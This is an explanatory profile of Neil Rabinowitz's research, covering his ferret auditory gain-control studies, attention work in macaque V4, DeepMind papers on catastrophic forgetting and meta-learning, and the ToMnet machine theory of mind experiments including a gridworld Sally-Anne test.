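# Neil Rabinowitz: from auditory neuroscience to AI research at DeepMind

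## Who is Neil Rabinowitz, and how did his career run?

Neil C. Rabinowitz has worked in both neuroscience and artificial intelligence. He earned his doctorate at Oxford with a thesis on hearing, spent about three years at New York University modelling groups of neurons, and then joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In AI he is known chiefly for two papers. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) introduced ToMnet, a network that learns to predict what other programs will do from their past behaviour. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022) proposed a way to train a program so that its reports about its own beliefs match what drives its behaviour. Rabinowitz was the first of six authors on the 2018 paper. He was the last of three on the 2022 paper and its corresponding author.

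### Oxford, 2008 to 2012

Rabinowitz started his doctorate at Oxford in 2008, according to Neurotree's entry *Neil Rabinowitz*. Users edit Neurotree, an online family tree that links neuroscientists to their supervisors, so its dates may be unreliable. The end of his doctorate is better documented. Oxford's library record for his thesis, *Contrast gain control in the central auditory system* (2012), lists the degree as a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD), the college as Merton and the research group as the Auditory Neuroscience Group, within the Department of Physiology, Anatomy and Genetics.

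In his thesis, Rabinowitz studied how neurons in the ferret's hearing system use a narrow range of firing rates to represent sounds that vary enormously. A neuron's firing rate is the number of brief electrical pulses it sends to other neurons each second. The rate usually rises when the neuron receives the kind of input it responds to, such as a tone of a certain pitch, but it cannot fall below zero or rise without limit. The neurons make good use of this range through contrast gain control, meaning that they become more sensitive when recent sound levels have varied little.

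Neurotree lists Jan Schnupp as Rabinowitz's doctoral supervisor. The Oxford record lists two supervisors, and the second was probably Andrew King, who wrote with Rabinowitz during the doctorate and just after it. But co-authorship is weak evidence of supervision, and King's role is unconfirmed.

Rabinowitz published his first paper on contrast gain control in *Neuron* in 2011, a year before he received his degree, and a follow-up in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in 2012. In 2011 he and King also wrote a short article for *Current Biology* on how people hear the texture of sounds. Another paper with King, on how the hearing system builds representations of sound that hold up against background noise, was published in 2013, after Rabinowitz had left for New York.

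### New York, 2012 to 2015

Rabinowitz did postdoctoral work with Eero Simoncelli at New York University from 2012 to 2015, according to Neurotree. Simoncelli has a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT and has been at New York University since 1996, according to his faculty page, the NYU Center for Neural Science's *Eero P. Simoncelli*. He studies how populations of neurons encode sensory information, and how later populations extract what they need for recognition, decisions and action. He also studies whether the same principles could improve man-made systems for processing images and sound.

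Rabinowitz stayed close to his earlier subject when he moved from Oxford to New York. Simoncelli had worked on gain control in vision for years, and had built models of sound texture, the topic of the *Current Biology* article. Rabinowitz's doctorate had mostly concerned how individual neurons adjust, but in New York he turned to how groups of neurons act together. In 2015 he published a paper in *eLife*, with Simoncelli and two others, on how attention affects the shared ups and downs in the activity of neurons in the visual cortex.

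Rabinowitz was publishing at an AI conference before his first DeepMind papers came out. His second paper from 2015, *The Local Low-Dimensionality of Natural Images*, was written with Olivier Hénaff, Johannes Ballé and Simoncelli. They presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main meetings for research on artificial neural networks. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists it under *Rabinowitz, Neil C*, one of its two author pages for him. He also kept publishing in neuroscience for some time. Neurotree lists a paper on smell from as late as 2018, with Rabinowitz as third author.

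### The move to DeepMind

No firm date is available for his move to DeepMind. His New York post ended in 2015, if Neurotree is right, and his first two DeepMind papers are dated 2016 in *Neil C. Rabinowitz*, an online author database's list of his computing publications. Papers take months to publish, so late 2015 or the first half of 2016 is a reasonable guess.

DeepMind's work at the time relied on artificial neural networks, which recur throughout his later career. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result on to further units. Training adjusts those weights little by little until the network's output improves. The design is loosely based on the brain, and a unit's output is roughly equivalent to a neuron's firing rate. Rabinowitz had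 spent seven years working out what neurons respond to, so these networks were a familiar kind of object to him, with the advantage that a researcher can inspect every unit and switch any of them off.

An agent is a program that observes an environment, such as a video game, a simulated maze or a robot's surroundings, and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. DeepMind built many of its agents around neural networks and trained them by reinforcement learning. In this method, the agent tries different actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, such as points scored in a game. Training makes the choices that led to more reward more likely in future. Nobody has to show the agent the right move, but it may need a very large number of attempts to find one.

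Meta-learning is a response to that slowness. Researchers train a system on many related tasks instead of one, so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. For instance, an agent that has practised in thousands of different mazes may have learned how to explore, which helps it in a maze it has never seen. Rabinowitz published two papers on the theory of meta-learning in 2019, and the method is also central to ToMnet.

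### Botvinick and Eslami

Matthew Botvinick, one of the two colleagues who matter most for what follows, arrived at DeepMind at about the same time as Rabinowitz and also came from brain research. He earned a medical degree at Cornell and then, in 2001, a doctorate in psychology and cognitive neuroscience at Carnegie Mellon, and later taught at the University of Pennsylvania and Princeton. In 2015 he took a sabbatical from Princeton to find out what DeepMind was doing. "I never left," he told Hartle (2019) in *Thinking Outside the Brain*, a profile for Carnegie Mellon. An undated Simons Foundation biography, *Matthew Botvinick, M.D., Ph.D*, gives 2016 as the year he joined, which may be when the visit became a job. By October 2019 he was DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and led a team of 50.

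Botvinick and Rabinowitz wrote at least three conference papers together. Rabinowitz is listed first on *Machine Theory of Mind* and Botvinick last, a position that often goes to a project's senior member. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018) is about how much a network depends on its individual units. *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (2019), like *Machine Theory of Mind*, is about predicting what agents will do, but in settings where several of them interact.

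S. M. Ali Eslami, a DeepMind researcher who worked on machine vision, was fifth author on *Machine Theory of Mind*, according to ML Anthology's *Rabinowitz, Neil*. He was also first author on the 2018 paper on neural scene rendering, which Rabinowitz and Botvinick co-authored.

### The large-team papers

Much of Rabinowitz's output at DeepMind consists of papers with long author lists. Besides the work on elastic weight consolidation, a method for helping a network retain old tasks while it learns new ones, the main ones are these:

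- *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) had a network learn tasks in sequence by adding a fresh set of units for each task, while the older units stayed fixed and passed on what they had learned.
- *The Predictron* (2017) described a network that builds its own simplified model of an environment and runs it forward to estimate future reward.
- *Neural Scene Representation and Rendering* (2018), Eslami's paper, trained a network to look at a scene from a few positions and draw how it would appear from another.
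- *Vector-Based Navigation Using Grid-Like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018) reported that a network trained to keep track of its own position developed units resembling grid cells, the neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves about.
- *Human-Level Performance in First-Person Multiplayer Games with Population-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained teams of agents to play Capture the Flag in a three-dimensional video game.
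- *Alchemy* (2021) supplied a test for meta-learning, a game of potions and stones whose hidden rules change from one round to the next.

Authorship alone does not show what he contributed to any of these papers. He is ninth of eleven authors on *The Predictron*, and could have contributed a crucial idea or a few weeks of help. Only *Progressive Neural Networks* has some further evidence. Google holds two US patents on the method, and Patent Leaderboard's page *Neil Charles Rabinowitz* lists him as an inventor on both. Under US law, an inventor must have helped conceive the invention, so the patents are better evidence of his contribution than an author list, though they do not show which part was his.

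The publication database lists 21 entries for Rabinowitz from 2015 to 2022, or 19 separate works if preprint and conference versions of the same paper are counted once. Six of the entries date from 2018, his busiest year, and they range from navigation to the inner workings of image-recognition networks. The three 2022 papers cover a narrower range, all connecting agents with language or explanation: *Tell Me Why!* used explanations to help agents learn, *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* used language to guide how they explore, and the causal self-talk paper had agents explain themselves.

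### After 2022

Rabinowitz's present position is unclear. His latest dated affiliation is DeepMind, on the causal self-talk paper of November 2022. The publication database lists nothing by him after 2022, but it also omits the neural scene rendering paper, so he may not have stopped publishing. The second of the two Google patents dates from October 2023, but patent offices often take years to grant a patent, so he may have left by then.

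Google's reports on its Gemini models credit staff by name, and Rabinowitz does not appear to be listed in either *Gemini* (2023) or *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The 2025 report credits more than 3,000 people, including Eslami, Andrea Tacchetti (first author of *Relational Forward Models*) and Andrew Lampinen (first author of *Tell Me Why!*). This is weak evidence that Rabinowitz had left, since employees who didn't work on Gemini would not be listed.

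His public position on AI risk and governance is just as unclear. Judging by their titles, none of the papers in the publication database is about AI policy or catastrophic risk. The nearest is *Should I Tear Down This Wall?* (2020), which appeared in a conference volume on ethics and the "governance of multi-agent systems". Governance there means the technical problem of steering a group of interacting agents, which has little to do with how governments should regulate AI companies. He may have said more in talks or interviews. Botvinick discussed such questions in public and told Hartle that AI systems should avoid "anything coercive or deceptive", but his view is not evidence of Rabinowitz's.

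## What did he find out about brains and artificial neural networks?

Rabinowitz's main papers on the brain are about gain, which is how much a neuron's firing rate changes for a given change in its input. He and his colleagues measured contrast gain control in the hearing system and found that it helps the brain represent sounds heard through noise. Later experiments on mice raised doubts about how much this gain control depends on the cortex. He also found that attention steadies the gain of neurons in the visual cortex. His papers on artificial networks cover forgetting, reliance on individual units, and the order in which networks learn.

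### Contrast in the ferret's auditory cortex

The steady hum of a refrigerator has low contrast, meaning its level hardly varies, while speech has high contrast. A neuron has to represent both with the same limited range of firing rates. If its gain were high enough to register small changes in the hum, speech would often push it to its maximum rate, where it could not distinguish loud moments from very loud ones. If its gain were low enough for speech, it would barely respond to changes in the hum.

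In his thesis, Rabinowitz found that neurons in the ferret's auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sound, adjusted their gain to suit the contrast of the sound. He found little sign that some neurons specialised in low-contrast sounds and others in high-contrast ones, which is another way the brain could handle both.

Rabinowitz, Willmore and colleagues (2011), in *Contrast Gain Control in Auditory Cortex*, recorded from 1,840 sites in the auditory cortex of eight anaesthetised ferrets. They played chords of 34 pure tones, changing the chord every 25 milliseconds and choosing each tone's level at random around an average of 40 decibels. The levels stayed within 5 decibels of that average in the low-contrast condition, 10 in the medium and 15 in the high, giving standard deviations of 2.9, 5.8 and 8.7 decibels. A smaller set of recordings from an awake ferret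 gave similar results.

They then fitted a two-step model to each neuron. The first step weights the recent sound at each frequency to capture what the neuron responds to. The second converts the result into a firing rate using a curve, which is steeper when gain is higher. Contrast made little difference to the first step, and 223 of 261 neurons kept the same preferred frequency throughout. But it changed the steepness of the curve a lot. When contrast fell roughly threefold, from 8.7 to 2.9 decibels, gain rose by a median factor of 2.01. When it fell only to 5.8 decibels, gain rose by a factor of 1.34.

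In 80 neurons tested at eight different contrasts, a simple formula described the average gain almost perfectly:

G = a / (1 + bσⁿ)

Here G is the gain, σ is the contrast, and a, b and n are constants fitted to the data. As contrast grows, the denominator grows and gain falls. Researchers had already used formulas of this kind, known as divisive normalisation, to describe neurons in the visual system.

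For example, a typical fluctuation in a sound with a contrast of 5.8 decibels might change a neuron's firing rate by 10 pulses per second. If contrast halved to 2.9 decibels and gain stayed fixed, a typical fluctuation would change the rate by only 5. The measured medians imply that gain would rise by a factor of about 1.5 (2.01 divided by 1.34), making the change about 7.5. The neuron would therefore recover about half of the lost response, whereas full recovery would require gain to double. Real neurons varied, and a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to any one of them.

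Neurons adjust quickly to changes in contrast. Rabinowitz and colleagues inserted one fixed chord into sequences that switched between high and low contrast every second. Of 63 neurons that responded reliably to the chord, 61 responded more strongly when the surrounding contrast was low, with a median firing rate 2.6 times as high. Neurons adapted with a time constant (the time needed to complete about two-thirds of the change) of 86 milliseconds after a switch to high contrast and 157 milliseconds after a switch to low contrast. One plausible reason is that a single extreme sound level is enough to suggest that contrast has risen, while it takes a run of similar levels to show that it has fallen.

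To explain why the compensation is only partial, Rabinowitz and colleagues suggested that the brain may use both strategies, with gain control narrowing the range of sounds and some specialised neurons dividing up what remains. Earlier studies had found auditory neurons that fire most at particular contrasts, which would be impossible if gain control removed every effect of contrast. The team also suggested that gain control may work best over the range of contrasts found in natural sounds. Their experiments did not test either idea.

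The mechanism is also unsettled. Contrast near a neuron's preferred frequencies had 2.4 times as much influence on its gain as contrast across the whole sound, but contrast at distant frequencies also had an effect. A neuron would need information from other neurons to respond to distant frequencies, so the adjustment probably involves a circuit. One candidate was a class of inhibitory cells called parvalbumin-positive interneurons, which help control gain in the visual cortex. Cooke, Kahn and colleagues (2020), in *Contrast gain control occurs independently of both parvalbumin-positive interneuron activity*, used light to raise or lower these cells' activity in the auditory cortex of mice. This changed the neurons' overall gain, but not how much their gain depended on contrast, so something else must be mainly responsible.

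### Does gain control begin in the cortex?

Signals from the ear travel along the auditory nerve, then through the midbrain and thalamus to the cortex. In his thesis, Rabinowitz argued that the cortex's gain control is "not simply inherited" from the midbrain, where he found that changes in gain were more varied and, on average, weaker. In *Constructing Noise-Invariant Representations of Sound in the Auditory Pathway*, Rabinowitz, Willmore and colleagues (2013) reported that the median compensation for contrast was 27% in the ferret's midbrain and 44% in its cortex, where 100% means full compensation. A computer simulation of the auditory nerve gave 11%.

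Lohse, Bajo and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuits underlying auditory contrast gain control and their perceptual implications*, found a different result in mice. Compensation was about as strong in the midbrain as in the cortex. It was somewhat weaker in the thalamus, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also silenced the auditory cortex by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons. Firing rates in the thalamus dropped by roughly a quarter to a third, but gain control in the thalamus and midbrain did not change.

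| Stage | Ferret: compensation | Mouse: compensation | Ferret: time constant | Mouse: time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midbrain | 27% | 70.8% | 35 ms | 28 ms |
| Thalamus | not measured | 55% | not measured | 79 ms |
| Cortex | 44% | 70.2% | 117 ms | 175 ms |

The ferret figures come from Rabinowitz and colleagues and the mouse figures from Lohse and colleagues.

The mouse study does not cleanly refute the thesis's claim, because the two studies used different contrasts and different species, and Lohse and colleagues thought that the midbrain might work differently in mice and ferrets. Rivalry between laboratories is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since two of Rabinowitz's Oxford co-authors, Andrew King and Ben Willmore, also worked on the mouse study. The claim may well be right for ferrets, but it is not a general rule about mammals. In mice, the cortex could inherit much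 of its gain control from earlier stages of the auditory pathway. In both species, adaptation becomes slower at later stages, which suggests that each stage adds some processing of its own.

Lohse and colleagues also tested whether contrast affects what people hear. Eight listeners compared the loudness of two bursts of noise surrounded by chords of low or high contrast. The smallest difference they could reliably detect was 38.8% larger when contrast was three times as high. This is expected from gain control, since lower gain should make small differences harder to detect.

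### Hearing through noise

The 2013 paper is about what this kind of adaptation is good for. Steady background noise raises the average level of a sound such as speech and lowers its contrast, because the peaks stand out less. A neuron that adapts to both changes should respond to noisy speech much as it does to clean speech.

Rabinowitz and colleagues played ferrets two recordings of speech and two of environmental sounds, adding noise at four levels, from 20 decibels weaker than the sound (the "clean" version) to 10 decibels stronger. They recorded 80 neurons or small clusters in the midbrain and 124 in the cortex, and simulated 85 fibres of the auditory nerve. Adaptation to both average level and contrast grew stronger along the pathway. They scored how well each neuron's baseline firing resisted noise, with 100% meaning that noise had no effect. The median was 87% for the simulated nerve,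 96% for the midbrain and 98% for the cortex.

To see what whole populations of neurons represented, they trained a decoder, a program that reconstructed the sound from the neurons' firing. They trained it only on responses to the clean sounds, then gave it responses to the noisy ones. Reconstructions from the simulated nerve resembled the mixture of sound and noise. Those from the cortex were closer to the original clean sound, and those from the midbrain fell in between. They also split each population into quarters by how strongly the neurons adapted to contrast. Noise affected the reconstructions less in the quarters that adapted more, which is good evidence that adaptation partly explains the resistance to noise.

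The cortex may still carry information about the noise, which the decoder could have missed because it learned to look only for the clean sound. A 2024 review, *Noises on*, describes neurons in the cat's cortex that responded to a bird's chirp in loud noise just as they did to the noise alone. The experiment also used only noise with constant statistics, like the sound of a vacuum cleaner, so it provides little evidence about how the brain follows one voice among many. Researchers are still working out which cells produce representations of sound that change little with noise. Suarez Omedas and Williamson (2026), in *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy*, looked for the groups of excitatory cells that build these representations within the mouse's auditory cortex.

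### Attention and shared gain

In New York, Rabinowitz studied changes in gain that have internal causes. A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, partly because its gain drifts up and down, and the gains of neighbouring neurons often drift together. Earlier studies had shown that attention makes neurons in the visual cortex fire more, makes their responses less variable and weakens the correlations between them. The last two effects seemed to suggest that attention changes how neurons are connected.

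In *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations* (2015), Rabinowitz, Goris and colleagues found a simpler explanation. They reanalysed recordings made over 36 days in two macaques from V4, an area in the middle stages of visual processing. The recordings covered 3,004 neurons or small clusters of neurons, with 50 to 130 recorded at once from both halves of the brain. The monkeys looked at a central point while striped patches flashed on either side of it, and had to notice when one patch changed angle. In each block of trials, the change was 80% likely to come on one side, and practice trials showed the monkey which side.

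The model multiplied each neuron's normal response to the picture by a gain with three sources:

rate = f × exp(uc + vd + wm)

Here f is the neuron's normal response, c is the cued side, d is a slow drift over minutes, and m is a faster fluctuation shared by many neurons. The weights u, v and w set how strongly c, d and m affect each neuron. The full model allows several shared fluctuations. The researchers knew only the picture and the cue, and had to infer everything else from the neurons' firing.

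Two shared fluctuations accounted for most of the pattern. Each mainly affected one half of the brain, although the model had no information about where the neurons were. When the monkey attended to one side, the fluctuation in the corresponding half became 23% less variable. This reduction alone explained 62% of the fall in individual neurons' variability and 71% of the fall in correlations between them, so there was little need to suppose that attention had changed the wiring.

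The fluctuations were also linked to behaviour. When the gain was higher in one half of the brain, the monkey was more likely to notice a change on the side that half monitored. After a monkey was rewarded for spotting a change on one side, the gains shifted to favour that side on the next trial, but this shift explained only 5–10% of the monkeys' tendency to favour a side that had just been rewarded.

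The fluctuations were largest in the neurons most useful for the task, even when the monkey was attending. Random noise should not be concentrated in those neurons, which suggests that the fluctuations are not just noise that attention suppresses. They may partly reflect the brain's attempts to control its own sensitivity, though the study could not establish this. The study was also a weak test of the assumption that the fluctuations multiply the response instead of adding to it, because it had usable responses to only one picture per recording day.

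Later studies suggest that a shared gain explains only part of how attention affects neurons. *Distinct population codes for attention in the absence and presence of visual stimulation* (Snyder, Yu and Smith, 2018) tested the idea that attention raises some neurons' firing and lowers others' before a picture appears. *Brain-state mediated modulation of inter-laminar dependencies in visual cortex* (2024) notes that attention's effect on gain in V4 also depends on the type of cell and its layer in the cortex.

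### Elastic weight consolidation

Rabinowitz's work on artificial networks often used methods or ideas from neuroscience. The three papers below date from 2016 to 2019 and mostly used networks that are tiny by today's standards.

A neural network that learns one task and then another usually loses its ability to do the first, because training on the second changes the weights that the first relied on. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed a remedy inspired by the brain, called elastic weight consolidation. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons strengthen and remain stable for months, even as it learns other things. Elastic weight consolidation similarly makes weights harder to change if an old task depends on them. Rabinowitz was third of the paper's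 14 authors.

To learn task B after task A, the network minimises this quantity:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᴬᵢ)²

The first term, L_B, is the network's error on task B. The second adds a penalty for each weight θᵢ that moves away from θᴬᵢ, its value after task A. Fᵢ, taken from a statistical measure called Fisher information, estimates how much the weight matters to task A, and λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back, with stiffer springs on more important weights. If Fᵢ is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, moving the first adds a hundred times as much penalty as moving the second by the same amount.

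Elastic weight consolidation worked well on a series of tasks in recognising handwritten digits, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Constraining every weight equally protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. The researchers also trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence, where playing all ten at human level would earn the maximum total score of 10. Agents trained in the ordinary way never scored above 1. With elastic weight consolidation, the agents learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. One likely reason is that the method underestimated the importance of some weights, since changes that should have been harmless still lowered the score.

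The review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) called the method promising but considered its wider usefulness and theoretical basis unresolved. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They again found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well. They too used digit recognition, so their result does not show how well the method works on large modern models.

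### Removing units

Some networks do well on new examples, while others mostly memorise their training examples. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett, Rabinowitz and Botvinick (2018) looked for an internal difference between the two kinds. A "single direction" is the activity of one unit or of a weighted combination of units. The researchers fixed more and more units at zero and measured how quickly accuracy fell, much as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage.

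They first forced some networks to memorise by shuffling the labels on their training images, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". These networks broke down with less damage than those trained on correct labels. The pattern also appeared without shuffling. Among 200 networks with the same design and training images, the five that did best on new images withstood the damage better than the five that did worst. In another test of 192 networks trained under different settings, the correlation between robustness to damage and accuracy on new images was 0.914.

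The paper's other main finding was that removing units that respond mostly to one class of image, such as cats, did no more harm than removing other units. Researchers often study these selective units because they are easy to interpret. In one set of networks, the more selective units were less important on average (a correlation of −0.428). So a unit's clear response to cats is poor evidence that the unit is important for recognising them. Morcos and colleagues did not test units that respond to simpler features, such as edges or textures.

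Later work gives reason to doubt that any one measure can reliably predict how a network will do on new examples. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tested eight measures one at a time, and none worked consistently well across different networks and training methods. The strong correlation from 2018 may depend on the kinds of network that Morcos and colleagues tested.

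### The order of learning

In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, which he wrote alone, Rabinowitz (2019) compared ordinary networks with meta-learners, which had already been trained on many related problems. An ordinary network learns by changing its weights. Once trained, the meta-learners in this study kept their weights fixed and learned each new problem through changes in their internal activity, which served as a memory.

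In the first experiment, both kinds of system had to discover a hidden rule that turned one list of numbers into another. Such a rule can be broken into components, some of which affect the output much more than others. Ordinary networks learned the strong components first. They took about 9 times as long to learn a component that was 50 times weaker, while the meta-learner took only 1.05 times as long. The meta-learner also needed roughly a thousandth as many examples.

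The second experiment used curves made by adding waves of different frequencies. An ordinary network took 6.4 times as long to learn the fastest wave as the slowest, while the meta-learner took 1.5 times as long. The third experiment, in which systems chose between options for reward, gave broadly the same result. In the first experiment, Rabinowitz also trained the meta-learner's type of network on a single problem. It then learned the strong components first, as an ordinary network does, so the difference came from practice on many problems rather than the network's design.

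Rabinowitz showed that the order in which a neural network learns structure depends partly on its earlier training. Researchers had been tempted to conclude that networks always learn the simplest or most important structure first. A half-trained ordinary network may have the broad pattern right and the details wrong, while a meta-learner performing about as well may have everything partly right. Rabinowitz pointed out that knowing which errors to expect could help people judge the safety of systems deployed before their training is complete. But the meta-learner's advantage was limited to familiar problems. When he gave it waves at frequencies absent from its training, it did not learn them at all.

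No direct follow-up appears to repeat these comparisons on large modern models. The question is still relevant because large language models can also learn a new task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Experiments on such simple problems cannot show whether these models learn a task's parts all at once, as his small meta-learners did.

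## How did he teach a machine to model other agents?

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues reported that their network, ToMnet, could predict when agents in a simple simulated world would act on beliefs that were no longer true. Researchers still credit ToMnet with starting the learning-based approach to machine theory of mind, although most recent tests are designed for the large language models behind chatbots.

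### Understanding without the mechanism

People understand one another without knowing anything about each other's neurons. Someone who sees a colleague pick up an umbrella can guess that she expects rain, wants to stay dry and is about to go outside. Psychologists call this ability to represent what others want, believe and intend "theory of mind". Rabinowitz and his co-authors followed a view from philosophy and psychology that a model of another person is good if it helps people predict and plan, even if it doesn't resemble what happens in the brain.

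They thought that a machine might learn such models of AI agents. A researcher can know every weight in a neural network without knowing what patterns it relies on or where it will go wrong. In experiments published the same year, Rabinowitz had looked for answers inside the network by removing units, whereas ToMnet uses only an agent's behaviour.

Interpretability was a strong motive. Other researchers had tried to redesign agents so that people could read their internal states, but Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted a separate system that would watch an agent and describe it in simpler terms. They also hoped such models would help with value alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), cooperation, teaching, machines' ethical decisions and communication with people. Their experiments are somewhat relevant to interpretability but did not test the other uses.

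Earlier researchers had mostly written their models of agents by hand, typically assuming that an agent plans rationally apart from some random error. A program could then infer the agent's goals from its actions. ToMnet instead learns to model agents through meta-learning, treating each new agent as a new task.

### ToMnet's three parts

Every experiment took place in a gridworld, a maze of 11 by 11 squares with walls and coloured objects. At each step an agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay put. ToMnet received the full layout of the maze and every move, but no information about the agent's rewards, its inner workings or which agent it was. It has three parts:

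- The **character net** takes in the agent's behaviour in past episodes, an episode being one run through one maze. It processes each episode separately and adds the results to form a character embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises what sets this agent apart.
- The **mental state net** takes in what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with the character embedding, and produces a second embedding for the agent's present state of mind.
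- The **prediction net** combines both embeddings with the current layout of the maze. It predicts the agent's next move, the object it will end up taking and the squares where it will spend its time.

Training adjusts all three parts together to improve the predictions. After training, ToMnet's weights hold information about agents in general, and the embeddings hold information about one particular agent. The nets are named for their intended jobs, but nothing in the design forces the mental state embedding to contain anything like a belief.

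### Random agents

The simplest agents had no goals. Each one chose among the five actions with its own fixed probabilities, wherever it was. The researchers created several "species" of these agents, using a number α to set how varied an agent's behaviour was likely to be. A typical agent nearly always repeated one action when α was 0.01, but mixed all five when α was 3. They trained each ToMnet on 1,000 agents from one species to predict an agent's next move from zero to ten of its past moves.

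This problem has an exact best answer. If an agent has made n moves and k of them were, say, "left", the best estimate of the probability that it will go left next is:

P(left) = (α + k) / (5α + n)

The formula works as if the observer had already seen each of the five actions α times. Before any observation, it gives each action a probability of 1/5. After one observed move, the probability of a repeat is (α + 1) / (5α + 1). For α = 0.01 that is 1.01/1.05, or about 0.96, and for α = 3 it is 4/16, or 0.25. After a single step to the left, an agent with α = 0.01 is almost certain to step left again, but the same step is only slight evidence about an agent with α = 3. Even after five steps to the left in a row, the probability of a sixth is only 0.40 for α = 3.

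ToMnet's predictions came close to these values, though the researchers hadn't given it the formula. It did best on the species it had trained on. When they trained it on a mixture of the two extremes, it learned to allow for both. They thought this unsurprising, since other work had shown that networks can learn to do statistical inference. They wanted to show that modelling another agent begins as an ordinary problem of statistical inference.

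### Agents with goals

In the second experiment, agents earned a reward for taking one of four objects, which also ended the episode. Each agent usually had one strong favourite. Agents lost 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. They planned the best route for their preferences.

After processing one full episode, ToMnet made predictions about a new maze that broadly matched what the agent did. In a harder version, it received only single moves from up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved with each extra move. Even with no past episodes, it made sensible predictions, such as that an agent would leave a corner or take the only object it could reach. When the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers and plotted it, the agents separated by favourite object, even though ToMnet had no instruction to work out preferences.

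The researchers then raised the penalty for each move to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents. A ten-step detour reduced an ordinary agent's reward by 0.1 but a high-penalty agent's by 5, more than any object was worth, so the high-penalty agents generally took the nearest object. ToMnet could often distinguish the two kinds of agent from one episode. If an agent had gone a long way for the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in a new maze. If it had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something nearby, whatever the colour.

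### Three kinds of trained agent

The agents in the third experiment were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, so nobody had designed their behaviour. To earn the full reward, an agent had to reach a marked square (the subgoal) before taking its favourite object. One kind of agent had memory but was blind, another could see the 5-by-5 block of squares around it but had no memory, and the third had both sight and memory.

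The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on another 120. Each set came from only 30 separately trained networks, because they made four agents out of each network by relabelling the objects it saw. ToMnet still had to predict the behaviour of networks that weren't used in its training.

Both embeddings improved ToMnet's predictions. Without either, it typically gave an unfamiliar agent's actual next move a probability of about 33%. This rose to 38% with the mental state net alone, 42% with the character net alone and 48% with both. (These are geometric means, calculated from the prediction errors in the paper's appendix.) ToMnet also distinguished between kinds of agent. It predicted that blind agents would carry on until they hit a wall, that agents with sight but no memory would take objects as they came across them, and that agents with both would explore and look for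 the subgoal.

The character embedding was hard to interpret until the researchers added a penalty for storing information in it, which pushed ToMnet to keep only what was useful. Some of the embedding's numbers then corresponded to the kind of agent and others to the agent's favourite object. The embeddings also split the agents without memory into two groups, one that explored mazes by following the wall on its left and one that followed the wall on its right. This is the paper's best evidence that ToMnet could help people understand AI systems, since it showed the researchers something they did not know about their own agents.

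### The Sally-Anne test

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether a child understands false beliefs. Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The child, who has seen everything, is asked where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the place where Sally left it, and children generally learn to give it at around age four.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the Sally-Anne test for agents with sight and memory. Whenever an agent reached the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four other objects would instantly swap places. An agent with a 5-by-5 view could notice a change up to two squares away. If its favourite object moved while out of view, the agent would head back to the old location, as Sally does in the original test.

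They trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others. In the test mazes, an agent saw its favourite blue object, then had to walk away to the subgoal, which was either near or far. The agent became much less likely to turn back if a swap happened in view, but its next move did not change if the swap happened out of view. ToMnet predicted this pattern correctly even though it could see every swap, so it had learned to separate its own information from the agent's.

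The result also held in ordinary mazes that the researchers had not arranged by hand. When agents had different fields of view, ToMnet inferred from each agent's past behaviour how far it could see and adjusted its predictions. The pattern was similar even when ToMnet's training included no swaps, so it could not have memorised how agents respond to them.

But ToMnet predicted that fairly distant changes would have some effect on the agents, which in fact ignored changes outside their view. It would make this error if it had learned a rough rule that nearby changes matter more, with a different range for each agent. Such a rule would predict behaviour based on false beliefs without representing the beliefs themselves. The experiment therefore shows that ToMnet took account of what agents could know, but not how it did so.

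The researchers concluded that this kind of theory of mind "can arise simply by observing competent agents" that see only part of their world. They did not credit the result to ToMnet's design, which they called very straightforward. If they are right, other networks trained in the same setting should learn it too.

### Predicting beliefs directly

In the last experiment, ToMnet had to predict the beliefs themselves. The researchers trained agents to report, at every step, how likely each object was to be on each of the 121 squares or missing. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. It correctly predicted that agents with narrower views would report more false beliefs. It easily distinguished blind agents from those with a 3-by-3 view, but not agents with a 7-by-7 view from those with a 9-by-9 view, perhaps because the last two kinds behaved so similarly.

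The agents' reports did not influence their actions. Both came from the same internal state, but an agent could in principle report one thing and act on another. Rabinowitz took up this problem in his 2022 paper.

Rabinowitz and colleagues doubted that this method would scale. It needs examples of what agents really believe, which are rarely available for people, and nobody could predict another's beliefs about every aspect of the world. They also acknowledged that they had worked only in gridworlds, that their observer could see everything, and that they had not yet put ToMnet inside an agent that must use its predictions to act.

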